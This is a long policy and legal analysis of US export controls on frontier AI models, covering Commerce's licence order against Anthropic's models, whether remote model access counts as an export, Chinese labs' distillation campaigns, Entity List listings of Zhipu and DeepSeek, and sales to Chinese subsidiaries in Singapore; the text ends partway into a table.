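Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide order. It concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadian and Chinese citizens alike. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds "without precedent".

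Commerce could reply that a model sold to a customer in Singapore may end up being used by one in Beijing. Lutnick's later letters refer to "diversion risks", and the February and June disclosures show that laboratories can reach Claude through intermediaries. But if that risk justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner, the list of countries in section 744.22 hardly limits BIS.

The difficulty with section 4817 is procedural. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because is-informed letters don't need formal approval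 from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be a good defence of a letter issued under section 744.22, but it doesn't address the members' question about identifying an emerging technology.

Under either ground, Commerce can require a licence only for exporting something that export law covers, and it is not clear that a person who types a question into Claude receives an export.

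### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's second letter shows that Commerce treated giving someone access to a model as exporting it. He wrote that he was permitting the trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and he did so by lifting the licence requirement for exporting it to them. The licence sentence that Bloomberg quoted mentions only exporting the models, so read literally, it might have bound Anthropic only if the company sent someone the weights.

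The legal test differs slightly depending on where the user is. If a customer in Toronto sends Claude a prompt, Anthropic has made an export only if it has sent an item out of the United States. If a Canadian visitor sends the prompt from a hotel in Chicago, there can be a deemed export without anything crossing a border, but only if Anthropic has released technology or source code to her. Neither user receives the model's weights, architecture or source code.

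Since 2009, BIS's published advice has favoured the view that nothing has been exported. Its opinion that year treated providing computing capacity over the internet as a service outside the EAR. BIS also considered who exports the data that a customer's computations produce. The rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) writes that a cloud provider is not the exporter of transfers that its user initiates and does not have to police them.

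BIS applied the same reasoning to a provider's staff in January 2011. According to Burns (2013), a presentation to university research administrators, that opinion held that a cloud company's foreign IT workers pose no problem because the company isn't an exporter. The 2014 opinion dealt with customers who use a program online without downloading it, which is close to how people use Claude. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter, and Mayer Brown says companies rely on them widely.

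The opinions protect a provider that offers storage or runs "pre-determined programs" on a customer's data, according to National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014), but the protection ends if the provider transmits controlled software or technology. A payroll program returns totals of the customer's own figures, whereas Claude may explain something the customer did not know. If the explanation concerned a controlled machine part, it would be hard to say that the customer had merely exported her own data. The opinions are therefore fairly clear about the model, which stays where it is, but much less clear about what it writes.

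*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the government's side. She writes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, is the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a strong argument for controlling a model's weights, but it does not show that a subscriber receives those weights.

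Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see further support for the narrow reading in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. They reason that Congress would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power. This is suggestive, but legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

### Distillation as a form of release

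When BIS revised its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that a foreign person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it. "Theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. For example, an engineer who walks past a controlled machine on a factory tour does not learn how to build one, though she might if she studied it for long enough.

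Commerce could cite distillation to get around this definition. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests the department could argue that, because a distiller can reproduce much of what a model can do from its answers, access to the answers ultimately amounts to access to the technology, just as a long enough look at the machine does. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories would help the government make this argument against the company.

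The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. With slow, difficult work, a skilled engineer can recover something like a program's source code from its object code. Yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code, so a company may give it to a foreign employee in Texas without a licence under that rule. If BIS doesn't treat sharing object code as a release of the source code recoverable from it, it is hard to see why the agency should treat Claude's answers as a release of Claude.

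The analogy is good but covers only part of the order, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports, which take place inside the United States. A company that sends object code to Shanghai has still exported software. For a laboratory in China, the better and simpler reply is that Anthropic sends it only text, not object code or source code.

In another respect, the analogy favors Commerce more than it should. Successful reverse engineering produces a close equivalent of the original program, while distillation produces only a different model that imitates the teacher at some tasks. So if reverse engineering doesn't count, distillation shouldn't either.

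Commerce's argument is stronger against a laboratory that has already distilled a model than against everyone who might. When Lutnick wrote his letter, almost all of the foreigners it covered had only held an account, which is the "potential access" that BIS said was not a release. An operator who has collected 28.8 million exchanges has had much more than potential access, and BIS could try to treat the whole campaign as a release. It would still have to show that the answers conveyed technology in the legal sense, and the laboratory would already have the data before BIS could gather that evidence.

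Anthropic might have had a separate defence, because the EAR exempt software that its owner has distributed widely to the public. The essay calls this a "plausible out", but it seems less promising than the argument about release, because Anthropic would have to say both that it had distributed Fable to the public and that no member of the public had ever received it.

### Whether a single answer can be controlled technology

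Rozenshtein's theory avoids the problem of release because it concerns a model's output. If Fable told a user how to build software for breaking into computers, its answer might count as "technology" because it would be information necessary for developing an item that the EAR cover. Anthropic would clearly have released that information, since the user could read it on her screen.

This is the most persuasive of the theories for dangerous answers. Export law has long applied to instructions sent by email or given over the telephone, and it would be strange if a company could avoid it by having a machine write them. But the theory doesn't fit Lutnick's order very well. He placed the requirement on the two models rather than on a class of answers, and he didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make. According to the Harvard essay, most of the answers at issue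 also didn't exist yet, so the objection about potential access applies here too.

If only some answers count as technology, the natural remedy is to block those answers. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous ones. Sacks and Anthropic dispute whether they could. Commerce lifted the ban after Anthropic trained a better filter, which fits a concern about particular outputs better than it fits the claim that all access is an export.

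The theory is less useful against distillation. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were mostly about coding and using software tools. An answer that repairs a shopping website is not information necessary for a cyberweapon, but a lab can still learn a great deal from a hundred thousand such answers. To apply the theory to distillation, Commerce would have to argue that the item under development was the Chinese lab's own model and that Claude's answers were necessary to develop it.

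"Necessary" is a hard standard to meet here. A developer could drop any single answer from a training set with little effect. The whole set might be necessary, but Chinese developers can also write examples themselves, pay experts to write them, or use another teacher model. The dispute over how much distillation contributes would then become a legal one. A government lawyer would need to prove something like the September advisory's claim that distilled data is the "critical core" of Chinese model development, and the public evidence doesn't establish that.

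DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. A score of seven out of ten, for example, would be even harder to classify as technology, though it would help the laboratory evaluate its own model.

### The missing classification

BIS normally controls a type of product by giving it an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Any company can look up the number and the rules attached to it to learn which exports need a licence. An is-informed letter, by contrast, applies to one company and can be secret.

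Commerce would not have needed to construct a legal argument from section 744.22 if there had been an ECCN for frontier models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an ECCN for certain model weights, but Commerce abandoned the rule in May 2025, more than a year before Lutnick's letter. To use that classification against Anthropic, the Trump administration would have had to revive a rule it had condemned as a burden on American innovation.

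The rule covering model weights would not have been enough in any case. Mayer Brown points out that it did not settle whether a model itself counts as technology. Since weights stay on the provider's servers, an ordinary customer would not have needed a licence. Rozenshtein thinks a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem that worried the government.

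BIS could write a new classification. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent ECCN. Officials would describe the capabilities that concern them, and every developer could then test its models against the description. That would remove the secrecy and the focus on a single company. But a classification only defines an item, and BIS would still have to explain why someone who uses the item remotely has received it.

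### A theory no court has tested

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal court in Washington and asked the judge to strike down the order, creating the first chance of a ruling. Legion, an American company that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and it also relied on the exemption for informational materials in sanctions law.

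Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, and no judge decided whether such access is an export. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, where Shutzer says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

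Commerce has not given up the claim either. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope" of the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. When he withdrew the controls, he cited a new assessment of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and did not say that BIS had lacked the authority to impose them.

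In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He would not confirm it, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models.

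Another member, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, since the president's executive order of 2 June only invites developers to share new models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". As he describes it, the BIS order serves as a warning, which can work on a company that would rather negotiate than spend months in court with its main product switched off. It does not work on a Chinese laboratory, because BIS cannot delay its releases.

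### What critics made of the order

*The Fable Fiasco*, published by R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can count crates of equipment and check serial numbers but can't do either with software. The argument is right about weights that anyone can copy, but wrong about hosted models. Anthropic's servers are a very effective chokepoint, since the company used them to cut off access worldwide in one evening, but it had no way to tell its customers apart.

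CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, also criticized the order, saying it hurt the people who defend computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns allied governments that Washington can withdraw access to American models within days, regardless of alliances. It recommends several precautions, including keeping open-weight models in reserve. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The order was meant to keep a capability from China's intelligence services, but it may therefore have sent some customers to Chinese developers, though neither source measures how many.

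Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that Washington should regulate AI at home instead. Anthropic objected more narrowly, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and open process, and that this order did not meet that standard.

### What a narrower order would add

BIS could target distillation better with an order that requires a licence only when an American company gives access to a customer in China or to a business with a Chinese parent. Section 744.22 would support that order more easily because it names China, but BIS would still have to tie the restriction to military intelligence. Anthropic would not have to shut anything down, because it already refuses those customers.

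The main weakness of such an order is that, by Anthropic's account, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax gained access even though the company had refused it. A federal ban would give Anthropic no new information about who was behind those accounts. An order based on nationality would be worse, because a company would have to check every user to identify the Chinese citizens. Greenberg Traurig warns that business customers would have to run similar checks on employees who use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool.

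The order would add legal penalties. Anthropic could not drop a licence requirement at will, as it could its present policy. Under the EAR, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. A provider that noticed hundreds of accounts paying with the same cards and sending the same prompts would therefore risk penalties if it ignored the pattern.

The same penalties could discourage a provider from reporting what it had found. Under a licence requirement, Anthropic's February post might have looked like an admission of 16 million unlicensed exports. The government learns about these campaigns largely from the companies, so BIS would need to protect those that report promptly.

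An order might also help against resellers. If access is an export, a reseller that passes it on to a Chinese laboratory may be making a re-export, and prosecutors could charge a violation without relying on Anthropic's terms of service. But an is-informed letter to Anthropic would bind only Anthropic. To reach resellers, and to stop distillers from moving to another American model, BIS would have to publish a rule that applied to everyone. That rule would rest on the same reading of "export" that Legion challenged, and a reseller facing prison would have a strong reason to challenge it again.

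## The Entity List: Zhipu AI and DeepSeek

Lutnick's order applied to the American company that ran the models. Commerce can also use the Entity List against a laboratory it suspects of copying them. BIS added Zhipu AI to the list in January 2025. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek the same year, but Commerce held the listing back.

### How BIS lists a company

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body that the Treasury sometimes joins, decides on listings. It may add a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The committee doesn't have to prove that the company broke a law.

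BIS relied on the risk part of this test in November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Even if that is true, it does not rebut BIS's claim, which was only that there was a risk.

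After the committee approves a name, Commerce publishes the listing as a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The approval has no legal effect until the rule is published. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS skip the usual public notice and comment period, so a company may have no chance to object before it is listed.

A listing covers more than direct sales from the United States. The rule that listed Zhipu requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. A distributor in Malaysia needs BIS's permission to sell Zhipu an American server, and so does a dealer in Shanghai who already owns one and wants to resell it to Zhipu. BIS often reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant gives a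 strong reason not to.

These restrictions limit only what others may supply to the company. It can still sell or give away its own products, even in the United States.

### Zhipu AI after its listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) states that they were added because they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. The stated reason was unrelated to distillation, and Anthropic did not publish its first accusations against Chinese laboratories until 13 months later.

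Zhipu replied that it had "all the core tech it needs" and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. The reply is weak evidence on its own, because any company in that position would want to reassure its customers.

Zhipu kept releasing models after the listing. GLM-5.4 came out in November 2026, 22 months later, although the larger GLM-5.5 was late. Evidently, a Chinese lab can still develop new models within two years of being listed.

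It is much harder to tell whether Zhipu would have done better without the listing. An analyst would need to compare it with a company that had the same staff, money and chips but that BIS had not listed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are the obvious comparisons, but they differ from Zhipu in too many ways for anyone to attribute a gap between their models and Zhipu's to the listing.

Zhipu and DeepSeek have both worked with Huawei, but BIS has listed only Zhipu. The chip controls that apply to every Chinese company could explain both cases, so Zhipu's work with Huawei doesn't show that the listing pushed it there by cutting it off from American chips.

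Those controls also make the first year of Zhipu's listing a poor test of the listing's effect. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to send Nvidia's H200 chip to any commercial buyer in China. The Trump administration then moved to case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Just Security. After that, DeepSeek or Moonshot could apply with some hope of success, while Zhipu could still expect a refusal. For these chips, the listing could have put Zhipu at a disadvantage only from January 2026, and only if its rivals obtained licences. In 2025, the listing would have mattered more for ordinary servers and software, which unlisted Chinese companies could often buy without a licence.

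An anonymous source told The Business Times that Zhipu's flagship was delayed partly by safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Zhipu was still using answers from American models long after BIS listed it. If so, the listing had not cut off its access to them, and the American companies' own defences were a bigger obstacle. This is only one anonymous account, but it is what one would expect if a listing covers goods and not models' answers.

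### Why DeepSeek is not on the list

BIS continued to add Chinese AI developers to the Entity List in President Trump's second term. In March 2025 it added 80 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS linked to AI models and chips for military use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the additions a "clear, resounding message".

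By late 2025 Kessler was reportedly trying to avoid listing any Chinese companies. The committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list that year, but Commerce had not published the listings, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). At least 75 of them were Chinese companies working on chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler feared escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

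*The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the decision to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May (Gyldenkerne, 2026, *Top US tech CEOs leave China with little to show*). The summit may explain why Commerce held back in the spring, but DeepSeek was still unlisted when Reuters published its report a month later. The wider trade truce fits the timing better, because BIS made its last additions in October 2025, shortly before it suspended another export rule as part of that truce.

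Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Reuters that this was the longest gap between additions in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. China's foreign ministry, asked about the report, accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

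Distillation may not have been the committee's reason for approving DeepSeek for the Entity List. The committee acted before February 2026, when Anthropic published its account of DeepSeek's traffic. Reuters did not report which facts the committee relied on, but in 2025 a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations and of trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

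BIS does not appear to have listed any laboratory for distillation since. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had not done so by 15 October 2026. The Megaspeed listings of 23 November ended a thirteen-month gap, but BIS based them on the risk of chip diversion. It listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex but not Alibaba itself.

Megaspeed's case also suggests that Commerce can be slower to act than the companies it regulates. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS acted, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. When critics asked why the government had taken so long, Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Lutnick and said Commerce "had the pen".

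### The day after a DeepSeek listing

The table assumes that Commerce publishes DeepSeek's listing tomorrow as an ordinary entry that names only DeepSeek, requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR and carries a presumption of denial. It also assumes that BIS keeps to its published view that cloud computing is a service.

| Activity | The day before | The day after |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Advanced chips need a licence. BIS considers some, such as the H200, case by case. | Ordinary servers and American software need a licence too, and BIS presumes refusal. DeepSeek keeps the chips it has. |
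| Renting computing power | DeepSeek can rent from data centres abroad, subject to the November 2026 rule on the chips those centres receive. | The listing changes nothing directly. Some data centres may drop DeepSeek as a precaution. |
| Querying an American API | Anthropic refuses DeepSeek under its own policy. | Anthropic still refuses. The listing may not make it illegal to answer. |
| Publishing weights | Anyone can download them. | Anyone still can, and existing copies keep working. |
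| American customers | They can run DeepSeek's models themselves or through an American cloud company. | They can continue, but need a licence to send DeepSeek any software or technology subject to the EAR. |

How much the listing adds to the controls on chips depends partly on whether it carries "Footnote 4", which BIS can add to an entry to extend it to foreign goods that contain American technology or were made with it. The footnote matters because American companies design most advanced AI chips but factories in Taiwan make them, and the EAR cover foreign-made goods only under special rules. BIS left the footnote off the Megaspeed entries. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that Megaspeed's listing would therefore have almost no effect on its ability to buy Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential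 loophole for lower-performance chips*.

BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesman said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS seems to have the better argument on advanced chips, because a separate rule already applies to them worldwide, but weaker foreign-made chips may still be allowed. An entry for DeepSeek would need the footnote to block those as well.

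A listing would do little to stop chip smuggling, which is already illegal. In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China.

Rented computing is a larger gap. According to Just Security, a listing alone does not cover the American cloud services that Chinese laboratories have used through intermediaries, or the data centres in Southeast Asia where they have trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule covers DeepSeek whether or not the bureau lists it.

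Listing DeepSeek would make no noticeable difference to most American users of its models, because running a published model on an American cloud company's computers sends nothing to DeepSeek. A software company that wanted to give DeepSeek unpublished code to improve a model would have to apply for a licence. Paying to use DeepSeek's API would generally remain lawful, though a customer who pasted a proprietary chip design into a prompt could be exporting technology to a listed company.

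### Queries to American models

The least certain row in the table matters most for distillation. CNAS explains that BIS does not currently treat cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items, so Anthropic might not need a license to answer DeepSeek's prompts.

CNAS wants BIS to list resellers and foreign routing services, but it says a listing "may not" prohibit American companies from processing requests. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory. CNAS is right to hedge, because Commerce's June order on Fable and Mythos treated access to a model as an export. If Commerce took the same view of DeepSeek's access to American models, listing DeepSeek would make it illegal to answer its prompts without a licence.

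CNAS expects a listing to make providers screen for listed companies and worry about their own reputations, even without a ban. This should most affect providers that do little to vet their customers, and have less effect on Anthropic, which already refuses DeepSeek access.

A listing may be more useful against companies that suppliers have never heard of. One of Reuters' sources made this point about lesser-known Chinese firms on the approved list, whose business American suppliers may not understand. Providers already know who DeepSeek is, but they might well not recognise the name of a reseller in Hong Kong. This is a good reason to list resellers as well as labs, even though the doubt about API queries applies to both.

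Resellers can also close and reopen under another name. CNAS suggests that BIS issue guidance with each listing, telling American companies to look more closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, infrastructure or payment channels with a listed one. Providers would then look for evidence of who is behind a business, which is more promising than checking names but more work.

### New subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

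Laboratories can change names too. The risk-intelligence company Kharon found that some listed Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security. BIS has sometimes taken years to list subsidiaries. It listed the server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not add six Inspur subsidiaries until March 2025, after the group had used some of them to get around the restrictions. With Zhipu, BIS listed nine related companies at the outset, but it could not name any created later.

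BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to solve this problem. The rule automatically applies a listed company's licence requirements to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Indirect and combined shares count. If BIS listed DeepSeek, and DeepSeek owned 25% of a joint venture in which Zhipu owned 30%, the rule would cover the venture even though neither laboratory owned half of it.

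The rule was in force for about six weeks. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under the trade truce, in which China suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, beyond the November 2026 end date that IAPS and Just Security expected. Dechert points out that BIS has not withdrawn or changed the rule, which will return after the suspension ends unless the agency acts again.

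Even if the rule were in force, it would leave gaps. It extends restrictions from listed owners to the companies they own, so the listing of Apex would not reach its parent, Alibaba. It would not cover a company that DeepSeek's founder owned personally unless BIS had listed the founder too. It also would not cover the independent resellers that the laboratories allegedly used. Subsidiaries would face only the restrictions on their parent, so the doubt about API queries would remain.

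### How extracted abilities spread to other laboratories

A listing may also come too late to stop what a laboratory has learned from spreading. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has gained capabilities from an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's models. It cites a March 2026 paper by Kai-Shen Huang, who calls this a "distillation cascade".

Suppose BIS lists MiniMax, and the listing somehow ends MiniMax's access to Claude. MiniMax has already trained a model on Claude's answers to coding problems and published the weights. Another laboratory, which BIS has not listed, downloads the model. It can run the model on its own computers and collect as many answers as it likes for distillation, or build directly on the weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nobody has sent anything to MiniMax, so nobody needs a licence. Anthropic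 has no account to close or traffic to inspect.

BIS could list the second laboratory too, but on weaker grounds. MiniMax allegedly used thousands of false accounts, whereas the second laboratory only downloaded a file its owner had made public. The committee could probably still argue that the laboratory threatened national security, particularly if it worked with the military, but distillation would add little to the case.

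The cascade has limits. A student model only approximates its teacher, so a model that learns from the student will probably lose more of the original's abilities. Published models also become outdated when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better one, and somebody has to extract answers from the new model before its abilities can be passed on. If the government could stop the few laboratories that extract answers directly, the rest would be left with older copies.

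The cascade is therefore a reason to act early, before a laboratory has published what it learned, but it is a reason to use the Entity List only if a listing would interrupt the extraction. CNAS does not estimate how much ability spreads between Chinese laboratories this way, and measuring it would involve the same difficulties as measuring how much they gained from American models.

### The case for listing

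IAPS recommends considering a listing because a laboratory now risks little by distilling. The Chinese companies presumably knew that they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead because the consequences were trivial compared with the value of the data. A listing would make the consequences more serious. IAPS also expects it to show cloud companies, chip distributors and equipment makers that dealing with the laboratory carries regulatory risk. A data centre in Singapore might turn DeepSeek away even if the listing did not require it to.

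This might close some of the gaps in the table, but it is hard to predict how far suppliers would go beyond the law. A large company with other American business has much to lose from a mistake, so it has more reason to be careful than a small reseller with no such business.

Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, writing in Just Security, goes further than IAPS and wants BIS to add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List as the first step in a campaign that could later include sanctions. He cites Zhipu's listing as a precedent and argues that the evidence of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts is more specific than the stated grounds for listing Zhipu.

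Khawam is probably right that BIS could meet the legal standard. The Zhipu precedent is less close than he suggests, though, because BIS listed the company for contributing to military modernisation. DeepSeek fits that precedent best. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The military could have downloaded those models without DeepSeek's help, so the contracts do not show that the company took part. However, US officials say it has willingly supported military and intelligence operations.

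Khawam and IAPS offer less evidence of this kind about Moonshot and MiniMax. If BIS listed them, it would have to do so mainly because of the extraction itself, a basis it does not appear to have used before. Listing them would therefore be a clearer response to distillation, and a clearer warning to other laboratories, than listing DeepSeek for its military ties.

The clearest benefit of a listing would be to restrict a lab's access to chips. Khawam notes that a listing with a presumption of denial would override the case-by-case review introduced in January 2026. A lab with fewer chips could make less use of the answers it collected, though the effect would be smaller if it could rent computing power abroad or buy enough Chinese chips.

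Khawam expects a listing to cause little immediate disruption to companies in the United States and allied countries. He would exempt discussions about AI safety so that American and Chinese researchers could keep discussing shared risks. But if American customers can keep using DeepSeek's models and paying for its services, a listing puts less commercial pressure on DeepSeek to change.

He also wants the government to tell the laboratories how to get the restrictions lifted, for example by ending their campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts. For this to work, a laboratory would have to believe that its own conduct decided the outcome. Reuters' account of DeepSeek gives it reason to doubt this. Commerce reportedly held the listing back out of concern for relations with Beijing, even though DeepSeek had not agreed to stop anything. The government understandably wants to avoid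 Chinese retaliation, but if trade talks can keep a laboratory off the list, its managers may reasonably expect those talks to matter more than whether they continue distilling.

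## Sales of American models to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

Some Chinese companies have bought American models openly, whereas the laboratories that Anthropic accused had allegedly hidden their identities. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both American companies confirmed it. The sales were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, even though the Pentagon has placed all three parent companies on its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

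### What the Section 1260H list restricts

Congress created the list in the defence authorisation act for 2021. Every year until the end of 2030, the Pentagon must name the Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Tencent was already listed when the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, on 8 June 2026. It removed ten the same day, which left nearly 200, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

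The Pentagon can designate a company as a Chinese military company even if it doesn't make weapons. It explains each designation in a sentence or two in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It describes Alibaba and Baidu as "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that manages China's state-owned companies, and as contributors to the defence industry because of their affiliation with the industry ministry. Its only stated ground for designating Tencent is that the company is indirectly affiliated with the Chinese army. The Pentagon doesn't cite distillation as a ground for designating any of the three.

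Section 1260H itself requires only that the Pentagon publish the names. An earlier provision, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, let the president use emergency economic powers against Chinese military companies, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. Congress has since attached restrictions to the newer list as well. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, describe several that matter here:

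- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew a contract with a listed company or with any company that a listed one controls. From June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products.
- Since January 2026 contractors may not use a listed company's AI products to carry out Pentagon contracts unless they obtain a waiver.
- The Pentagon may not give contracts to a company that employs lobbyists who also represent a listed company.

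These restrictions apply to the Pentagon and its contractors, but they do not stop an American company from selling to a listed company. A contractor would need a waiver to use Alibaba's Qwen to write software for the Pentagon, but OpenAI would not need one to sell its own models to Alibaba. The Pentagon also cannot buy from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, because Alibaba controls it.

The list is indirectly linked to export law. BIS restricts the supply of some items to military end users in China, and Kobes and colleagues treat a 1260H designation as a "red flag" that obliges a seller to investigate before providing anything subject to the EAR. But the legal criteria for a 1260H designation differ from the definition of a military end user, so the seller may find that the listed company is not a military end user. If answering prompts is a service outside the EAR, the seller has no duty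 under it to investigate.

After the June update to the list, the House Select Committee on China said that no American company should do business with anyone on it, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. The committee would need new legislation to make this political demand binding.

### Why OpenAI and Google could sell

The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* explains that export controls apply to particular companies and places, and that Singapore is not restricted. But BIS can also control an item wherever it goes, as it does with advanced chips. The controls also don't cover these sales because BIS has no export classification for frontier models, and its published opinions treat the online use of a program as a service.

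If those opinions hold, OpenAI could probably have sold API access to Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou without a licence too. OpenAI's policy is to refuse customers in mainland China. The Singapore address therefore mattered mainly because the American companies' own rules depend on where a customer is. Commerce could have required a licence for either sale under the broader reading of "export" it adopted in June.

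The Next Web also reports that current rules block direct access to a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. This was wrong when the Financial Times published its findings, because Lutnick had already withdrawn the controls on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 had never been under an export order.

Some of the sales may have taken place before the companies were "blacklisted", because Alibaba and Baidu were added to the list only a month before the report. OpenAI suspended Alibaba's API access in June, so it could have served Alibaba through the API for at most about three weeks after the listing.

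### Three companies' rules

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to groups majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those groups operate. It was the first American AI company to refuse customers because of Chinese ownership, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025). An Anthropic executive said the aim was to limit what China's military and intelligence services could gain from its technology.

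| Provider | Customers in Hong Kong | Chinese-owned companies in Singapore | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
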